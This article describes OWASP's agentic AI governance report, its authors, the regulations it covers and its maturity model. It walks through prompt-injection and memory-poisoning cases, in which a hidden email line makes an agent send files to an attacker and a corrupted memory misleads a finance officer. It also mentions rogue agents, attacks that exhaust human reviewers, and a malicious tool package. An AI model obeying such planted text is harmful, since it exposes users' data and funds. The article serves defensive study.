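# OWASP's "State of Agentic AI Security and Governance" report

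## What the report is and who wrote it

*State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* is a report on how organisations, regulators and standards bodies deal with the risks of AI agents. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan steps and act through software tools, with some independence from human approval. Volunteers at OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, published version 1.0 in August 2025 (the 2025 edition) and a heavily revised version 2.01 in June 2026 (the 2026 edition). OWASP describes both editions in the same words on its website, despite the revisions. Most press coverage is about the 2026 edition.

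### OWASP and the Agentic Security Initiative

OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its best-known work is a Top 10 list of security risks in web applications, which developers have used since the early 2000s. In 2023 a group of volunteers wrote a similar list for applications built on large language models, and that effort grew into the OWASP GenAI Security Project. In March 2026 OWASP (2026) counted more than 25,000 project members, and in September OWASP (2026) reported over 30,000. Far fewer people do the writing. In *Agentic Security*, John Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the work on agents, lists a core team of nine for it, with hundreds of contributors around them.

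The project divides its work into initiatives, which are working groups whose charters it must approve, according to OWASP's *Initiatives*. The Agentic Security Initiative covers agents. When OWASP (2024) launched it in December 2024, the founders argued that planning, long-term memory and tool use open up attacks that guidance for chatbots did not cover. They were also unsure how people could keep checking what agents do once several of them work together and talk to each other. The Initiative holds a weekly open meeting, and Sotiropoulos describes its method as "expert backed, but community driven" in an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. Volunteers draft a document, outsiders comment on it, and a board of named experts then reviews it.

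OWASP's guidance has no legal force, but it matters because others build on it. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) report that Microsoft cites the Initiative's catalogue of threats in its work on how agents fail, that NVIDIA draws heavily on its threat-modelling guide, and that the web-hosting company GoDaddy runs a naming service for agents based on one of its proposals. A security team can then find the same terms in a supplier's product and in its own risk review, even though no regulator asked for them. Some of the influence also comes through individuals. Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's code of practice on AI cyber security, and that guide is now part of a standard from ETSI, a European standards body.

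The list of adopters comes from the Initiative's own leaders and concerns their technical documents on threats. It is not evidence that anyone has changed their practice because of the *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*.

### An agent at work, and how it goes wrong

Suppose an employee wants to summarize a long email thread. With a simple chatbot, she pastes in the text and gets a summary. An agent opens the mailbox itself, decides which messages to read, fetches an attachment if it seems relevant, and can send a reply.

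Sotiropoulos uses a case like this one, a variant of a real flaw in Microsoft's Copilot known as EchoLeak, to show what an attacker can do. The attacker sends the company an email with a hidden line asking the reader to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments. When the employee later asks for her summary, the agent reads the hidden line along with everything else, treats it as part of the task, and emails the files to the attacker, without her having clicked on anything suspicious.

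This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text placed in material it reads as an instruction. It is hard to prevent because a language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of tokens, and there is no reliable way to mark some of those tokens as commands and the rest as data, as Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* explains.

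The company that runs the email agent is its deployer, which is a separate role from the developer of the model inside it. The deployer usually can't change how the model reads text, but it can decide which mailboxes the agent may open and whether the agent may send anything without being asked. Much of governance consists of choices like these.

One such choice is to keep a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve an agent's action before it takes effect. If the employee had been required to approve the outgoing message, she might or might not have noticed the attachments. Approval protects a company only to the extent that the person approving knows something the agent didn't tell them. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker corrupts an agent's memory, and the agent then assures a finance officer that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy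 requirements. The officer trusts the assurance and approves the fraudulent payment, which goes through.

All of these controls require the organisation to know that the agent exists. Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use without their organisation's knowledge or approval. If the employee had connected her work mailbox to an assistant she found online, nobody in the security team would have set its permissions.

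### From a planned "landscape" to a published report

The report seems to have started as something broader. In December 2024 OWASP promised several outputs, including an "Agentic Security Landscape" that would relate the Initiative's work to other bodies' lists of threats and document the available security tools. By the spring of 2025 the plan had grown into a report in four parts, covering regulatory context, incident analysis, the "solutions ecosystem" and future trends. Rock Lambros, a security consultant, and Kayla Underkoffler outlined it at a workshop held alongside the RSA security conference, where the programme, *Agentic Security Open Workshop*, listed them for the landscape session. OWASP's summary in *Open Agentic Workshop* lists the intended readers as chief security officers, AI developers, security researchers and policymakers. It also notes that regulation is fragmented and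 that it is difficult to tell which incidents are specific to agents.

Part of that plan probably became the 2025 edition. OWASP has published no statement confirming this, but there is decent circumstantial evidence. Lambros presented the plan and was later a key contributor to the published report. The regulatory part of the plan matches the report's main subject. The working group that OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* lists as "Agentic State of the Market" still uses a chat channel named after the landscape report.

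According to OWASP, project co-chair Scott Clinton announced the governance report and a separate Agentic Security Landscape in the same talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. The Landscape is a quarterly map of commercial and open-source products, and OWASP's *Agentic AI Security* lists its edition for the third quarter of 2025. The volunteers most likely split one plan into two documents, with laws and governance in the report and solutions in the Landscape. Incident analysis, the workshop's second part, did not become prominent until the report's 2026 edition.

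### The 2025 edition

This account of the 2025 edition's contents relies on OWASP's summaries and on people who worked on the document, not on the full text of version 1.0. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 1.0* (2025) describes its scope as the frameworks, governance models and global regulatory standards that shape the adoption of agents, and its readers as developers, security professionals and decision-makers. Joshua Beck, who contributed to the report, describes a more senior audience in *OWASP Agentic AI Security*, saying the aim was to give guidance to every "C-suite level security professional".

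By that description, the 2025 edition is a review of laws, frameworks and practice. Neither OWASP nor Beck mentions a survey of managers, which reports titled "State of" are often based on, but there may have been one.

The full list of authors is also uncertain, but Lambros and Beck both worked on the report. Lambros, then chief executive of his own consultancy, RockCyber, discussed its themes in an interview, Pure Storage's *Why Designing for ‘Unknowable Unknowns’ is the Only Viable Strategy*. He argued that companies should stop trying to prevent every failure and build systems that can withstand failures nobody foresaw. He also wanted controls that operate while an agent is carrying out a task, such as checking each step against policy and deleting old entries from its memory. He gave these views in the interview, and they shouldn't be read as the report's text.

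OWASP dates version 1.0 to 5 August 2025. Some accounts say July, perhaps through confusion with a companion document, the *Securing Agentic Applications Guide*. The Initiative released that guide, a technical manual for developers, on 28 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance*.

That manual is for engineers who need advice on architecture, logging or authentication, and the governance report is for managers who need to know which laws apply and who in the company should answer for the agent. The Initiative's other guidance builds on the catalogue of attacks in a third document, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, published at the start of 2025.

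### The Top 10 and the 2026 edition

On 10 December 2025 the Initiative published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, the companion document that has drawn the most attention. It sorts the risks of agents into ten categories. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies gave input.

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions steer the agent towards an attacker's aims |
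| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, for instance to delete valid records |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with credentials that exceed its task |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party tool or model brings malicious content into the agent |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
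| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False entries in the agent's memory distort later tasks |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others that rely on it |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation leads a person to approve something harmful |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose |

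The hijacked email summary falls under ASI01 and the fraudulent payment under ASI09. The 2025 edition could not have used this list, which came out four months later. The 2026 edition organises its material around it.

The largest change from the 2025 edition is in the evidence. The 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, as Help Net Security puts it, while the 2026 edition cites recorded software flaws, vendors' warnings and breach reports for nearly every category of risk. Zenity's *AMA Webinar* lists other additions, including a running tracker of incidents, a revised classification of agents, a maturity model for companies that adopt them, and sections on agent identity and the origin of software components. Zenity also counts the regulatory landscape as new, but regulation was already a main subject in 2025, so this must mean that the coverage was rewritten. A forerunner of the classification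 appeared in January 2026, when Sotiropoulos was showing audiences an "exposure spectrum" of eight kinds of agent, from assistants embedded in office software to networks that span several organisations, with the relevant Top 10 entries under each. The 2026 edition has nine adoption tiers, with shadow AI at the bottom.

The 2026 edition came out in early June, but the exact day is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine reported in advance that OWASP would release it on 1 June 2026, while other accounts give 3 June. The web page for OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* has no date. The version number might mean that OWASP quickly corrected a version 2.0, which would explain the two dates, but OWASP hasn't said so.

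### Who the authors work for

Zenity credits the 2026 edition to Lambros, Keren Katz, Ariel Fogel and Evgeniy Kokuykin. All four have ties to the security business. Fogel is a researcher at Pillar and Kokuykin is chief executive of HiveTrace, and both companies sell security for AI systems. Katz was a senior manager at the security company Tenable when the Top 10 came out. Lambros still has his consultancy, and OWASP's *Rock Lambrose* also lists him as director of AI standards and governance at Zenity, which sells security and governance software for agents.

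Zenity has several ties to the project. Underkoffler, who presented the landscape plan with Lambros in 2025, is now the company's director of AI security and policy advocacy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Kayla Underkoffler*. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury sits on the Initiative's expert review board. The company also hosted the authors' question-and-answer session on the 2026 edition, and its *The OWASP GenAI Security Project presents the Top 10 for Agentic Applications* offers a guide to mitigating the ten risks with Zenity's own platform.

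The project's funding comes partly from the same industry. Most of the eight new sponsors that OWASP welcomed in March 2026 sell security products. The same announcement listed five former sponsors that larger companies had since bought, which OWASP took as a sign of its frameworks' role "in shaping the AI security market". If the frameworks do shape that market, the sponsors have a commercial interest in what goes into them.

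However, anyone may comment on drafts, and the review board includes Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, and two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. For the Top 10, Sotiropoulos also lists consultations with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its financial regulator, and with companies such as Airbus and JPMorgan, which buy more security products than they sell. It is less clear how closely any of these people read the governance report.

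Open review of this kind will probably catch a simple mistake, such as a wrong reporting deadline, because several hundred people read the text. It is much less likely to catch an assumption that most of those readers share, and five of the eleven experts whom OWASP lists on the board work for Cisco, Microsoft, Zenity or Exabeam, which all sell security products. The report's account of the law is easy to check against the statutes, and a reader can mostly take it at face value. Nothing suggests that anyone slanted the text for an employer, but the advice on which kinds of monitoring and control a company needs deserves more suspicion, because several of the people giving that advice work for firms that sell such tools.

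## What the report says about laws and standards

The 2025 edition seems to cover the European Union, the United States, South Korea, China and Singapore. Elevate, a consultancy, summarises OWASP's findings on each in a blog post titled *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance in 2026*. Despite the title, most of the regulatory news in the post dates from spring 2025, so Elevate was probably working from the first edition. The post also mixes OWASP's findings with other industry reports without distinguishing them. Where the post gets a law wrong, the mistake may be Elevate's rather than OWASP's.

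### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law in every EU country. It regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It has no separate category for agents. Few duties apply to an agent that summarises email threads, but the same agent becomes a high-risk system if a company has it rank job applicants.

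Elevate reports that the Act requires human review and explainability for high-risk applications, which is roughly right. Article 9 requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to look for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and reduce them. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires the deployer to keep those logs for at least six months. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to build the system so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it.

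Article 14 of the EU AI Act scales human oversight to a system's risk, autonomy and context, which is weaker than requiring a human in the loop at all times. It could allow a bank's lending agent to decide routine applications while a trained employee watches and can halt it. The bank would still have to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which separately restricts fully automated decisions about people.

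The EU AI Act is poorly suited to agents whose behaviour changes. A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance. An agent can change without anyone editing it, because it accumulates memories and gains access to new tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. The paper recommends that providers start by listing the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

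The Act also contains little about what an agent may do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores six regulatory regimes on how far they reach into each layer of an AI system, with zero meaning no reach. The average is 1.9 on the four "classical" layers and 1.0 on the four that concern agents. These scores are judgements, so the decimals don't mean much, but four of the six regimes get a zero on the layer for the agent itself. In the AI Act, only the deployer's general duties and the stop button apply to an agent's actions. The paper's example is MedScan AI, a medical system in an Indian health centre that can order a confirmatory test without asking anyone. If its maker sold it in Europe, it would comply with the AI Act, but that wouldn't settle whether it should be allowed to order tests on its own.

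The Act covers agents, because Article 3 defines an AI system as one designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy". *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) therefore overstates its case in claiming that the Act contains no reference to autonomous AI systems, although the Act's drafters wrote few duties with agents in mind.

The EU AI Act's timetable has changed since both editions of the report came out. Most duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A company that works from the old dates will prepare too early, which does little harm. The delay matters more to a deployer that was relying on Article 14 to make its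 supplier build in a stop button, because it now has to ask for one in the contract.

### Texas, and what HB 149 contains

The United States has no general federal AI law. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes voluntary federal standards and a patchwork of state laws. Consumer law also applies. Elevate mentions the Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado, which advertised an AI detector as 98% accurate when it did about as well as a coin flip. That case was about advertising and did not involve agents.

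Texas HB 149 is one of the state laws. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, about six weeks before the 2025 edition appeared. Elevate reports that the law requires state agencies to write AI policy plans, conduct impact assessments and maintain audit trails. Elevate also reports that agents "under this law" must have human oversight checkpoints, and that Texas mandates human override for real-time decisions.

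As enacted, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* contains none of these duties. The law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and health care providers to tell patients. It also bans certain deliberate abuses, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide or crime. The state's attorney general enforces the law and must give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The penalty is up to $200,000 for a violation that a court finds cannot be fixed.

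The closest thing to an oversight duty is the attorney general's power, after a complaint, to ask a company for a high-level description of its monitoring and safeguards. A company with no safeguards would have to admit that, but lacking them would not by itself break the law.

Elevate is right about the 60 days. It also reports that a company can rebut liability by substantially complying with a NIST risk profile, but the statute allows this only if the company discovered the violation itself, through an internal review, while following NIST's profile or another recognised framework.

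The mix-up has two plausible origins. An earlier bill, from December 2024, would have required impact assessments for high-risk systems, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, but the legislature didn't enact that version. A separate law for public bodies, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, has been in force since 1 September 2025. It requires state agencies and their vendors to assess any system specifically intended to decide, or largely decide, someone's access to a government service. It also orders the state to write a code of ethics that addresses human oversight and control, but it has no override rule for real-time decisions. It is unclear whether the confusion began with OWASP or with Elevate.

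HB 149 would do little about most agent failures, because its bans depend on intent and an agent that goes wrong has usually done something its deployer never intended. Law360's *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation* points out that the law has no risk tiers and doesn't treat unequal outcomes alone as proof of discrimination.

### South Korea, China and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding and took effect on 22 January 2026, after the report's 2025 edition came out. It requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI to manage its risks, keep documentation and arrange human supervision. Article 30 requires them only to try to obtain certification, which is weaker than the risk certification mandate Elevate reports. Elevate also says the Act mandates transparency and continuous compliance.

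China has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services, and in September 2025 it added a duty to label AI-generated content. Elevate's summary mentions algorithmic transparency and data localisation. The transparency duties are in the algorithm rules, but those on localisation come from China's cybersecurity and data protection laws, which apply whether or not a company uses AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives China a 3 for its rules on synthetic content but an average of only 1.0 on the agentic layers, the same as the EU.

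Singapore has changed the most. Elevate describes the country's approach as voluntary guidelines on ethics and explainability, which was accurate in 2025. On 22 January 2026 the government released a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at Davos. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, call it the only formal framework dedicated to agents and note that neither the EU nor the United States has an equivalent. The framework acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent and instead lists common features, such as "some degree of independent planning and action taking". It advises companies to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make particular people accountable for it, add technical controls and tell users what they are responsible for. The framework is still voluntary, but it contains more guidance written for agents than any of the binding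 laws above.

### NIST and ISO

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary American guide that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it complies. The certificate covers the company's management system and doesn't guarantee that a particular agent is safe. It doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act either, because the Act gives that benefit to harmonised European standards. The international standards body is now working on certification for AI systems themselves. AI Pulse Daily Brief (2026) reported in June that members had begun a 12-week vote on a draft framework for such schemes.

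Legislators can give a voluntary standard legal weight by referring to it in a law. HB 149 does this in its internal-review defence, and S.B. 1964 requires the Texas code of ethics for public bodies to align with NIST's framework. Texas agencies therefore have to take the framework into account, though it remains voluntary for private companies in other states.

Neither standard covers agents in much depth so far. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* finds no reference to agents in NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds a brief mention in NIST's Generative AI Profile, a later supplement, and considers this gap the easiest to close because NIST could revise the text. NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, but it hasn't yet produced a standard for companies to follow.

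### The 2026 edition's four deadlines

The 2026 edition tracks 42 regulatory instruments across 10 jurisdictions, according to Help Net Security. That count gives some idea of how much a multinational's lawyers have to review, but it is a poor measure of how much law there is on agents, because "instrument" can include voluntary frameworks and most of the laws above barely deal with agents.

Help Net Security picks out four deadlines for reporting incidents, which come from DORA, NIS2, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. DORA is the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, which each member country writes into national law. The RAISE Act and SB 53 regulate the developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models.

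| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | The firm classifies an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after the firm learns of the incident |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning |
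| RAISE Act | Frontier model developers | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| SB 53 | Frontier model developers | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The RAISE Act isn't in force yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Under her memo, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred; the memo is reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some older commentary gives July 2027.

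New York's RAISE Act does not cover companies that only use a frontier model. The law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explains that a "frontier developer" is someone who has trained such a model. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* adds that the law targets catastrophic harm and covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* states explicitly that deployers are not regulated as a class.

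### A bank's agent deletes customer records

Suppose a German bank uses an agent to clean up duplicate customer records, and the agent runs on an American company's frontier model. At 2 a.m., with no attacker involved, the agent misjudges what counts as a duplicate and deletes the records of 150,000 customers. Staff find out at 9 a.m., when customers complain that they can't log in.

DORA applies to the bank. It defines an incident to include any unplanned event that compromises the security of the firm's systems and harms its data or services, even if there is no attacker. Under the detailed rules, an accident like this is major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two thresholds, which include more than 100,000 affected customers and more than two hours of downtime for an important service. This one crosses both. If the bank classifies it as major at 1 p.m., the first notification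 is due by 5 p.m. If classification takes all day, the notification is normally due by 9 a.m. on Wednesday at the latest. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final one about a month later.

The other three deadlines don't apply. NIS2 covers banking, but DORA's reporting rules replace those of NIS2 for financial firms, so the bank doesn't have to send a separate 24-hour warning. (Germany may still require it to send a copy of the report to the national cybersecurity authority.) The RAISE Act and SB 53 bind the model's developer, which has nothing to report either. In SB 53, "critical safety incident" covers only events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

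The bank does face a deadline under the GDPR, which isn't among the four. Accidental destruction of personal data counts as a breach, and the bank must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, for instance because it restored everything from a backup before customers suffered. The AI Act adds nothing here, even after December 2027, because tidying up records isn't a high-risk use.

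If the bank were American and had no European business, DORA and the GDPR would not apply either. US federal banking regulators require a bank to report a sufficiently serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred. A deployer that memorised the four deadlines would miss this one too. It would do better to list the laws that apply to its sector and location.

### Whether short deadlines require continuous monitoring

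A four-hour reporting deadline is, taken alone, a weak legal argument for the continuous oversight that the 2026 edition recommends for advanced agents, because none of the four reporting periods starts when the agent acts. In the example, the bank lost no reporting time during the seven hours between the deletion and the first complaint. If nobody had noticed until Friday, DORA's reporting period would have started on Friday.

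The deadlines require the bank to act quickly only after it discovers an incident. The bank needs someone on duty who can judge whether an incident is major, and logs detailed enough to show what the agent deleted. Ordinary monitoring could meet these needs, and a careless bank that discovers an incident late could still report it on time.

For banks, the duty to monitor comes from other parts of DORA. Article 9 requires financial firms to "continuously monitor and control" the security and functioning of their systems, and Article 10 requires them to detect anomalies promptly. A bank that noticed the deletion only on Friday might therefore meet its reporting deadline and still be in breach. Some larger firms must also test their defences against simulated attackers. Kroll's *Regulatory Cliff Edge* argues that these tests should now include attacks by autonomous agents, and reports that 55%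 of organisations are cutting or not increasing their spending on such exercises. Kroll is a consultancy with a stake in the subject, but its reading of DORA is reasonable because the law expects the tests to copy real attackers' methods.

The legal case for continuous monitoring is weaker outside finance. NIS2 requires proportionate security measures, including incident handling, but has no general requirement to monitor every system constantly. The AI Act will require deployers to monitor high-risk systems, but not until December 2027 at the earliest. An online shop whose agent issues refunds may fall under neither law. The GDPR would still require the shop to protect customers' data, but probably no statute would require it to monitor refunds continuously, though leaving the agent unmonitored would be unwise.

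## The governance practices it describes and the gaps it finds

If no law specifies how closely an online shop must supervise its refund agent, the shop has to decide. The 2025 edition seems to have recommended that companies supervise an agent closely at first and give it more independence as it proved reliable. The 2026 edition focuses more on whether a company can supervise the agent at all.

### Earning independence

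Elevate gives the fullest account of the earlier approach, under the name "adaptive governance", though some details may come from its other sources. The basic idea is probably OWASP's, because the 2026 edition also lists "autonomy ladders" among the features of a well-governed company.

An agent starts in assisted mode. In the shop, it would read each refund claim and recommend a decision, but an employee would decide. The shop would log the recommendations and decisions and compare them. It would move the agent out of assisted mode only once the logs showed stable precision, a low false-positive rate and "controllable replication behavior", which presumably means the agent doesn't start copies of itself without permission. Clear thresholds let an auditor see later why the shop trusted the agent.

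The shop needs both of the first two measures. Suppose the agent handles 900 valid claims and 100 invalid ones, and approves 890 of the valid claims and 10 of the invalid ones. Its precision, the share of its approvals that were correct, is 890 out of 900, or about 99%. Its false-positive rate, the share of invalid claims it approved, is 10%. If the shop looked only at precision, it would promote the agent despite that false-positive rate.

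After the agent is promoted, software enforces machine-readable rules, such as a maximum refund, while the agent works. The shop also runs automated red teaming, in which software attacks the agent to find faults. If a test shows that the agent pays any claim containing a forged note from a manager, the shop can add a rule that sends such claims to an employee. According to Elevate, updates like this take effect in minutes, while a new software release could take months. A rule written that quickly will probably block the attack the test found but miss some variations on it.

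A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the agent makes no serious mistake in 1,000 claims, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. This estimate assumes future claims will resemble past ones, but an attacker will try to send something the agent hasn't seen.

*Knowledge Activation* (2026) recommends the same gradual increase in trust for agent "skills" (packaged instructions for a task), but bases it on automatic checks of the agent's work as well as on its record. The shop's software could confirm that an order exists and that the refund doesn't exceed the price, which would work even on an attacker's first attempt.

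*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that an agent should have no more autonomy than its organisation is prepared to answer for. It sets out five levels of permitted autonomy, from "hands on" to "mind off", and predicts that most real agents will stay in the lowest three. Good logs might show that the refund agent can work alone, but the shop's managers would still have to decide whether to accept responsibility for its mistakes.

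### Where existing controls fall short

The main gap Elevate reports is between the access a company means to give an agent and the access the agent actually has. Companies usually grant permissions by job role but enforce those roles unevenly for agents. Coding agents make this worse because they often have the credentials to change a company's software and release it to customers.

Elevate also describes three kinds of attack: misusing an agent's tools, impersonating a user or agent, and "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", which exploits a reviewer's limited attention. All three names match entries in *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, the Initiative's catalogue of attacks, so this part of the post probably comes from OWASP. The third attack is a problem for staged autonomy because the first stage relies on an employee reading each recommendation properly.

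The 2026 edition is more specific about which controls fail. Many companies put a gateway in front of an agent to inspect its inputs and outputs. Geordie's *Securing AI Agents Means Following Behavior, Not Boundaries* quotes the edition's warning that data a gateway would block "may flow freely through observability infrastructure", meaning the logs and monitoring tools that record the agent's actions. A gateway also offers little protection if an attacker takes over a supplier that already has broad access to the company's accounts, because the attacker is then using valid permissions.

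Approval before launch also loses value once the agent starts to gather new context, load tools or change its own settings. The edition therefore recommends comparing what an agent does with its approved workflow in real time, and stopping it within seconds if it departs from that workflow. Geordie sells security for agents and carried out a technical review of the edition, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. Still, the examples are convincing, and a company can easily check the one about logs on its own systems.

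### The Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model

The 2026 edition turns this into a decision tool, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, which combines two scales. The first scale is the nine adoption tiers.

| Tier | Kind of agent |
|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI |
| AT1 | An assistant inside a supplier's product, fully under the supplier's control |
| AT2 | An AI platform that works with the company's data but can't run arbitrary code |
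| AT3 | An agent that an employee sets up on a low-code or no-code platform, acting on real data |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code, on a local machine or in the cloud |
| AT5 | A custom agent that the company builds, with its own choice of identity, tools and limits |
| AT6 | An agent connected to outside tools |
| AT7 | Several agents working together |
| AT8 | Agents working across organisations |

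The other scale is the governance maturity level.

| Level | Name | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unaware and ad hoc | No policies for agents and very little logging |
| 1 | Experimentation without guardrails | Pilot projects with no defined limits, occasional attack tests and no clear owner |
| 2 | Policy-defined, human in the loop | Formal policies, a named owner, human approval for high-impact decisions and periodic monitoring |
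| 3 | Integrated, continuous oversight | Real-time monitoring, kill switches and machine-readable policies |
| 4 | Adaptive governance | Controls that the organisation keeps adjusting as agents, threats and regulations change |

Some press accounts, including Infosecurity Magazine's, list only AT0 to AT5 and levels 0 to 3. The names also vary. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* calls level 1 "initial awareness", which sounds much safer than experimentation without guardrails.

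The tiers mostly describe how a company gets an agent and what the agent connects to, so they are only a rough guide to danger. An AT4 coding agent with administrator privileges could do more damage than an AT5 agent that only answers questions about opening hours. VPN Central reports that the edition treats autonomy as a separate property, with supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous agents in every category. A company therefore needs to know both an agent's tier and how independently it works.

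The matrix puts the tiers on one side and the levels on the other. Ariel Fogel, one of the edition's lead authors, presented it in June 2026 with its cells in three colours. Green means that governance matches the agent, and yellow means that the people responsible may not see everything it does. Red means that the company is running the agent without adequate governance, and Fogel advised against operating in those cells.

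### A refund agent at level 1

Suppose the shop's refund agent checks deliveries through a courier's tracking tool and pays customers through a payment company's tool. These outside tools make the agent AT6. The shop is at level 1, because two developers built the agent as a pilot and nobody has set a maximum refund or decided who is responsible for the agent. The 2026 edition's matrix marks AT6 at level 1 as a critical gap.

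One reason is that an outside tool can change after the shop has connected it. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to an outside service. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions, then added a line of code that secretly sent data out. A shop at level 1 has no continuous monitoring and probably no list of the tool versions its agent uses, so it could easily miss such a change.

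The shop can strengthen its controls, starting with a named owner, a refund limit and a register of the agent's tools. It would then need monitoring that flags unusual refunds as they happen, a way to stop the agent at once, and credentials that expire quickly so that stolen ones are of little use. Fogel argues that stronger versions of ordinary security measures won't be enough, because agents work at machine speed. If the shop reviews its logs once a week, the agent could repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone looks.

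The alternative is to give the agent fewer permissions. Help Net Security describes a guideline from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent working without human approval may do no more than two of three things: read private data, take in material from unvetted sources, and send anything out of the company. The refund agent does all three, because it sees customers' orders, reads whatever customers write and sends out money and messages. The simplest way to reduce its permissions is to let it draft refunds and replies for an employee to send.

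The shop could also disconnect both outside tools, which would make the agent AT5. That might not be enough, because a shop at level 1 still has weak oversight of an agent that handles customer data.

Cutting permissions is less convenient for the shop but takes effect the same day, while better controls could take months. It therefore makes sense to cut permissions now and restore them as the controls come in. This resembles the staged autonomy of the 2025 edition, but adds the condition that the shop must be able to oversee an agent at the next stage before giving it more independence, even if the agent has a perfect record.

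### Why agents that work across organisations need level 3

The 2026 edition rules out AT8 for any organisation below level 3. If the shop's agent arranges returns directly with a supplier's agent, the shop can't set the other agent's permissions or switch it off, and it probably can't read its logs. The shop can only watch its own side of the exchange and cut the connection when something looks wrong, which requires the real-time monitoring and kill switches of level 3.

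At level 2, the shop would depend on periodic checks and on employees approving important decisions. Geordie reports the edition's warning that human review can't keep up with an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 2,000 decisions an hour would take 17 people working continuously. Level 2 requires approval only for high-impact decisions, which reduces the load, but the shop then needs a reliable way to identify them.

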